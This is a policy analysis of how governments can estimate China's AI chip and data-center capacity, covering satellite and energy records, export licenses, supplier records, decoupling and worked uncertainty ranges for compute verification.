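**Construction.** Satellite images of Horinger show that villages were cleared to make room. Converting an existing factory would avoid most of that. Building underground would hide the building but not the construction work, and Scher and Thiergart note that agencies already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction. New power lines might still be visible.

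Grid records of electricity use, whether shared or stolen, could expose a large, steady load. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests converting a site's energy use into an estimate of its computing. But smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run day and night, so a data center beside one would be hard to pick out. A site with its own generators would not appear in grid records.

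Infrared satellites can look for data centers by finding buildings whose temperature hardly changes during the day. A government could hide the heat by releasing it into a river or through the cooling towers of a power station, which already gives off far more, or by putting the chips in the sea. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater centers big enough to train leading models. China already has a publicly known underwater AI center off Hainan, with 2,000 petaflops, or about 2,000 H100e at 16-bit precision.

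A site with thousands of servers needs electricians, cooling technicians, equipment suppliers and researchers, any of whom might talk. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers because countries would sign the agreement they propose only if people were very worried about AI. That reasoning gives little ground for expecting whistleblowers in China today, where there is no such agreement and the penalties for passing on secrets are severe. Suppliers may be a better source. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that data centers need many specialized parts besides chips, so the records of the firms that make them could help expose a hidden site.

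Chip counts also put an upper limit on how much a government could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced, and no hidden site could hold more than that. This limit is loose because a smuggled chip may still be on the books of the company that imported it, and so count as traced. It also depends on estimates of how many chips factories made and who bought them.

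### Records that Beijing could close

Satellites can pass over China without its consent, but China can stop publishing tenders, approvals and papers. Its security laws already limit what companies may share with foreigners. In 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, cut off many foreign institutions from parts of its collection.

Closing the remaining public sources would have drawbacks. Local governments publish tenders to get competing bids and reduce corruption, and they advertise their data centers to attract customers. Companies that want to sell shares need investors to believe their accounts. Researchers want other people to read their papers. These reasons for openness are strongest for ordinary projects and weakest for the military ones that foreign governments care most about.

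Beijing could also leave the system open and remove only the revealing details. Without the occupancy rate at Horinger, analysts would have had to guess how full the buildings were, and their estimate could have been about a third higher. A buyer of restricted chips can leave out the chip's name. In December 2025 Beihang University, which is under American sanctions, published a tender to rent "H200-level" computing power. A search for "H200" would still have found that tender, but would have missed one that gave only a speed in petaflops.

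## How much of the view would decoupling remove?

If the United States and China stopped trading in chips, machines, memory and cloud services, most of the suppliers' records would stop, though satellites would still pass over Inner Mongolia and Chinese researchers would still write papers. The loss would be uneven, because suppliers know different things and their records go out of date at different speeds. Washington and Beijing have already cut some of these ties, which provides some evidence of what information is lost.

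### How far the separation has gone

Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20s before Washington halted the sales in April 2025. Washington relented that July, but Beijing then discouraged purchases. The H200 has had a similar history. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress on July 14, 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first sizable deliveries arrived in August but were a small part of each company's allowance, which *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put at up to 100,000 chips. Reuters reported that by mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no current plans to resume.

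The H200 figures differ enormously depending on which record an analyst picks:

| What the record covers | Chips |
|---|---|
| Chips in license applications | 3.4 million |
| Chips in licenses approved by May 2026 | 879,000 |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong in early November | 600,000 |
| Chips Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 25, at about $23,000 each | 100,000 |
| H200s that each of several big internet companies had received | 10,000 |

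The Hong Kong figure comes from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the matter. At one H100e each, those chips have more computing power than all the legal purchases in ChinaTalk's count. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so an official adding up exports could credit China with 600,000 H100e that nobody there is using. Nvidia's sales for the quarter were equal to only about a sixth of the stockpile's value, so it had probably not sold most of the chips.

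Chinese chips have filled much of the gap. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), published in August, forecast that domestic products would take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. Other estimates roughly agree. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 880,000 H100e this year, and Nvidia's 100,000 licensed chips would be about a tenth of the combined total. But the forecast probably leaves out smuggled chips. If smugglers bring in as much as ChinaTalk estimated for 2025, about 312,000 H100e, Huawei's share of new computing power inside China falls to about two-thirds. Counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would lower it further.

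Other ties have been cut to different degrees. Legal sales of HBM to China ended in December 2024. Chinese companies can keep renting large amounts of computing abroad until February 17, 2027, when their providers will need a license to continue. Foreign companies still sell China large numbers of chipmaking machines, mostly for factories that the United States has not restricted.

### What would go, layer by layer

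Ending a trade stops new records on the same day, but old records can stay useful for years.

| Layer | Records that would stop | How long the old ones stay useful | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | License files, invoices, delivery addresses | A year or two | Smuggling cases, tenders, satellite images |
| Rented computing | Contracts, hours used, power, traffic | Weeks | The operators' old bills |
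| Foundry work | Orders, design files, wafer counts | Until the last wafers become products | Teardowns |
| Memory | Number of stacks sold to each customer | Until buyers use up their stock | Teardowns, Chinese memory makers' accounts |
| New machines | Which factory bought what | Many years, with growing gaps | Satellite images, Chinese machine makers' accounts |
| Spare parts and service | Parts orders, engineers' visits | Months | Very little |
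| Design software | Customers, tools and sites | Until the chip appears, often a year or more later | Teardowns, Chinese software firms' accounts |

**Finished chips.** Nvidia's past sales records would still accurately show what China bought, but they would matter less each year. Legal purchases were about 16% of ChinaTalk's total for China. If that total doubled every year with no more legal sales, their share would fall to 8% after one year and 4% after two. Some of the old chips would also have failed or changed hands.

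**Rented computing** is the largest part of China's computing, and records of it would go out of date fastest. A chip that Nvidia sold to Alibaba in 2023 is probably still in a Chinese data center, but a customer that stops renting may have moved its work anywhere. Under the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security will consider license applications case by case, so it could approve some rentals on condition that the operator reports on them. If it refuses nearly all of them, it will learn who was renting at the start of 2027 but little after that.

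Operators could also stop buying American chips. An export lawyer quoted in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) said that overseas data centers might have to either certify that they serve no Chinese customers or turn to Nvidia's competitors. If a Malaysian operator filled a building with Huawei chips for Chinese customers, American exporters would have no invoice for the chips and BIS would have no license file.

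Decoupling would end TSMC's lawful foundry work for Chinese customers, including phone makers, and with it TSMC's knowledge of what those companies are designing. Front companies would remain a problem, because one set up to order chips for Huawei could register in Singapore instead of China. The November rule addresses this risk by leaving designers in the five countries with a diversion risk fewer ways to show that an advanced processor is not a controlled chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that try to use factories in third countries.

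**Memory.** HBM is the best example of what happens after a cutoff because its cutoff was two years ago. Huawei's stockpile was a good guide to its output only while the stock lasted. In 2025 Huawei seems to have built its Ascends almost entirely with foreign memory. By Epoch AI's figures for 2026, only about a third of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will contain old or smuggled foreign memory, and the rest will probably use Chinese memory. The Korean companies' sales records are therefore good evidence for nearly all of Huawei's output in 2025 but only a minority of it in 2026.

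**New machines.** Lists of machine sales would stay useful longest, because a lithography machine can run for well over a decade. If China could buy no more machines abroad, an analyst could still use the old lists to work out a factory's maximum output. That maximum would become less reliable as Chinese companies supplied more of the machines. Some of those companies are listed on Chinese stock exchanges and publish their sales, but their accounts seldom show which factory a machine went to.

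**Spare parts and service.** Installed machines need parts and repairs for years. If this support ended, suppliers would lose contact with the factories at once, but the factories could keep running for a while on stored spare parts, Chinese copies or parts taken from other machines. Observers would therefore lose information long before China lost production. Suppose a factory has 14 lithography machines that can support 47,000 wafers a month, and its managers strip three of them for parts. Capacity would fall to about 37,000 wafers. A service engineer would notice, but an analyst with only the sales list would still count 14 machines.

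American engineers have already lost this contact with China's most advanced factories, and the MATCH Act would reduce what ASML has left.

**Design software.** Vendors' records give the earliest warning of a new chip, since engineers need the software long before a factory makes anything. In late May 2025, Washington told the leading vendors that they needed licenses to sell to China, but it lifted the requirement in early July. The interruption probably hid little information, because customers already had the software installed and had little time to replace it. A permanent ban would push them toward Chinese software or pirated copies, and vendors would no longer learn which companies were starting to design chips.

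### A worked estimate

ChinaTalk's four estimates can give a rough idea of how much uncertainty decoupling would add. The calculation here is this report's illustration, not ChinaTalk's result or a forecast.

If China's computing doubled in a year and the mix of sources stayed the same, the additions would equal the existing stock: 460,000 H100e of legal purchases, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 domestic and 1,026,000 rented abroad. World capacity has grown faster than this, so doubling isn't an extreme assumption.

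Each source keeps its 90% range. The ranges are combined by squaring the distance from each middle estimate to the bottom of its range, adding the squares and taking the square root. Without legal purchases, the distances are 258,500 for smuggled chips, 344,000 for domestic chips and 426,000 for rented ones, which combine to about 606,000. The middle estimate is 2.38 million, so the bottom of the combined range is about 1.77 million. The top is calculated the same way. The combined ranges are probably somewhat too narrow, because the errors may not be fully independent.

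Cutting off machines, parts and memory would leave domestic chips in place but make them harder to count. The range for domestic chips would then run from half to double the middle estimate. This fourfold range is as large as the gap between the US government's figure for Huawei's 2025 output and the outside estimates.

| What has stopped | Middle estimate of yearly additions (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Top of range divided by bottom |
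|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,840,000 | 2,230,000 to 4,050,000 | 1.8 |
| Legal sales of foreign chips | 2,380,000 | 1,780,000 to 3,580,000 | 2.0 |
| Chip sales and cloud access | 1,360,000 | 930,000 to 2,270,000 | 2.4 |
| Chip sales, cloud access, and sales of machines, parts and memory | 1,360,000 | 840,000 to 2,630,000 | 3.1 |

Ending chip sales makes the least difference. Legal purchases are the best-measured part of China's computing, but also a small part, and if they ended, analysts would know that this part was zero. The width of the range would fall only from 1.82 million to 1.80 million H100e, because nearly all the uncertainty is in the other three sources.

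The table is calculated as if China doesn't replace what it loses. If the remaining sources all grew by the same percentage to make up the difference, the other numbers in the row would rise but the ratio in the last column would stay the same. The ratio would change if the demand moved to a source that is hard to measure. If smugglers supplied all 460,000 H100e that China used to buy legally, the ratio in the second row would be 2.3 instead of 2.0.

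Cloud access has the same problem. The third row assumes that renting stops, but Chinese companies could rent through front companies. An observer might then know only that rentals were somewhere between zero and 1.8 million H100e. If the middle estimate is that half of the rentals continue, the overall range would be about 1.2 million to 3.45 million, a ratio of 2.9. A ban that companies can evade could leave Washington knowing less than it does now, while China kept much of the computing.

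The bottom row probably overstates how many chips China would make. Factories without foreign parts or memory would produce fewer, at least at first, but observers would struggle to tell how many fewer.

The estimate also ignores changes in the mix of computing, and rented computing may be growing much faster than the rest. Technopolis News reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. At around $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that is 0.9 million to 1.2 million chips, or 2.2 million to 3.1 million H100e if they are as powerful as the B200. Some of the lost sales would be to customers with no connection to China, because they would also need licenses in Malaysia and the other four countries. Even if only half were for Chinese users, one year's additions abroad would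 exceed ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing Chinese companies were already renting.

### Would continued sales keep the view?

Supporters of selling chips to China can argue that customers have to answer questions that other companies don't. BIS said that its conditions on H200 sales would provide "additional transparency on the commodities being exported." Chinese companies that bought only from Huawei would not have to meet those conditions.

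Sales also give Washington leverage, because it can threaten to cut them off. The threat of blacklisting restarted end-use checks in China after October 2022, but it would have no effect on a company that bought no American goods.

Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a broader commercial case in April, when he said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News. He was defending his company's sales, but the point about leverage doesn't depend on his motives.

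Tang and Tran reply that H200 sales give China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have, which helps it develop better models. The quantities support their argument. The 879,000 chips that BIS had approved by May would provide about as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for 2026. That would be a lot of computing power to give China in exchange for declarations that the buyer makes before delivery. After delivery, American officials know the chips' address and have, at best, the right to ask for a visit, and BIS makes few visits.

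Much of the disagreement is about whether a legal sale replaces a chip that China would have got some other way. If it doesn't, the sale adds a well-documented chip to a poorly documented total, and the uncertainty stays as large as before. If it replaces a smuggled chip, the uncertainty shrinks. In the worked example, moving 460,000 H100e from smuggling to legal sales would reduce the width of the range by about a third, from 2.7 million to 1.8 million.

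There is some evidence that legal chips replace smuggled ones. ChinaTalk thinks that the H20 ban gave Chinese companies more reason to smuggle, since they had been using the H20 to serve their models. But about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were probably Blackwells, which are much faster than the H200, and their buyers may not settle for an older chip. Because Beijing limits H200 purchases, Washington also can't decide by itself how many legal chips replace smuggled ones.

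Chip sales are therefore a poor way to get information. If a government is willing to provide computing power to learn how it is used, renting is much better, because the operator can record every hour of use and end access the same day. A seller can't do either with a chip in Shenzhen. Renting still helps a rival train models, though, and Chinese companies may prefer operators whose records Washington can't easily get.

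### Did the controls cause the separation?

Critics of the controls argue that they drove China to build the industry that now makes its computing harder to see. Before October 2022, Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's best chips and had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. The controls gave Huawei customers and gave its engineers specific problems to solve, such as how to make a useful AI chip without HBM. TrendForce writes that China's AI sector responded to restrictions on high-end chips by speeding up efforts to build a domestic supply chain.

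Others think Beijing would have done this anyway. In 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls, it set up a national fund to invest in the chip industry. It has also held back purchases of the H200 since Washington began to allow them. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted by Technopolis News, says Beijing would rather create demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

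The H200 episode is weaker evidence for this than it looks. By 2026 Washington had three times cut off chips that China was buying, in October 2022, October 2023 and April 2025. Even a government with no plan for self-sufficiency might hesitate to rely on a supplier with that record. Chinese companies seem less reluctant than their government, judging by their license applications.

Most likely, Beijing wanted a domestic industry all along and the controls gave that industry the customers it had lacked. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so the size of their effect is a matter of judgment. Washington can no longer restore the old trade, and the visibility that came with it, by lifting its own restrictions. It opened a route for the H200 in January, but ten months later most of the chips were in Hong Kong.

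### Records that exist because of the controls

Export controls can reduce what trade reveals, but they also create records. Before October 2022, nobody needed a license to sell an A100 to a Chinese cloud company, so BIS had no license files on those sales.

Export controls led to the China-only chips, which are the easiest to count. They also led to license applications, foundry reports and criminal cases. Without the controls, prosecutors could not have subpoenaed Megaspeed's suppliers over their shipments, which would have been legal. Without the November rule, the US government would have no prospect of an official list of large overseas data centers with Chinese customers.

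These records have their own gaps. License files cover only people who applied, and indictments usually cover events from a year or two earlier. The more a government restricts, the more business moves to people who avoid leaving records. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips may be missing from the financial and supply-chain records that officials would otherwise use to find them.

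Information probably doesn't rise steadily with trade. Unrestricted trade creates commercial records that officials have little reason to collect, while licensed trade creates official records. A complete ban leaves officials with criminal cases and whatever they can photograph. A government that cared only about information would license a good deal of trade and inspect it often, but governments also care about how much computing power a rival gets.

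### The case for keeping production concentrated

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, cares about supply chains for a different reason. He thinks governments may one day decide that advanced AI is too dangerous to keep developing, and asks whether they would still be able to stop. The plan he considers would ban training runs above a certain size and put every sizable group of AI chips in a monitored data center. Officials would track chip production so that new chips went only to those data centers.

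The plan is feasible only if inspectors can count new chips as factories make them. At present they could, because few factories make high-end AI chips and few companies supply those factories. If many countries could make the chips, inspectors would have to watch far more places and might miss some. Barnett thinks tracking production is much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. He also thinks that if a government lost the ability to track production, regaining it would be difficult, though not impossible.

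He therefore calls the concentrated supply chain "a governance asset" and recommends export controls on chipmaking machines to preserve it. At a minimum, he would let the machines go only to places likely to comply with future inspections. He would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent from large cloud companies instead, which would keep the hardware in a few big buildings.

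The argument is strongest for countries that have no advanced chip industry and little prospect of building one without imported machines. Withholding the machines from those countries keeps the number of factories small with little loss of visibility into foreign AI computing.

China is a harder case because it already makes AI chips, and controls on machines have encouraged it to develop its own equipment. If it succeeds, the world will have two concentrated supply chains, and the United States and its allies will have legal power over only one. China's would still depend on a few companies, such as SMIC for processors and CXMT for memory, so inspectors would have a manageable number of factories to visit if China let them in. Otherwise, foreign governments would have to rely on satellites, teardowns and spies.

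Barnett's plan assumes that the United States and China would agree to inspections, so a separate Chinese supply chain would not necessarily defeat it. But inspectors would need a count of the chips made before the agreement, and suppliers' records would be one of the few ways to check what China declared. In the worked example, one year without trade leaves a gap of about 1.8 million H100e between the bottom and the top of the range. At DeepSeek V3's utilization, that is enough to run nearly five 90-day training runs of 10²⁷ operations at once. Several years of decoupling before an agreement could leave a much larger gap.

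For now, most of the world's new AI computing comes from factories whose records Washington and its allies can ask for. Decoupling would leave those records largely intact, but it would hide the smaller share of computing that interests American officials most.

### What is the view worth?

None of these arguments rests on a direct measurement of how useful the view is. Barnett argues that concentration makes monitoring easier, but he doesn't estimate how much less governments would know without it or what mistakes they would then make. ChinaTalk comes closer by publishing its ranges, which show where better records would help most. It also calls for rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, since rented computing is one of its two largest sources of uncertainty. But a narrower range is useful only if it would change what an official does.

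BIS may soon be able to partly test outside estimates of rented chips. By March 2027, it should have license applications from overseas data centers with large Chinese customers. It could then compare its own total with ChinaTalk's range and King's much wider one to see how far those estimates were from the operators' records. If BIS published its total, others could make the same comparison, though the figure would still be a lower bound.
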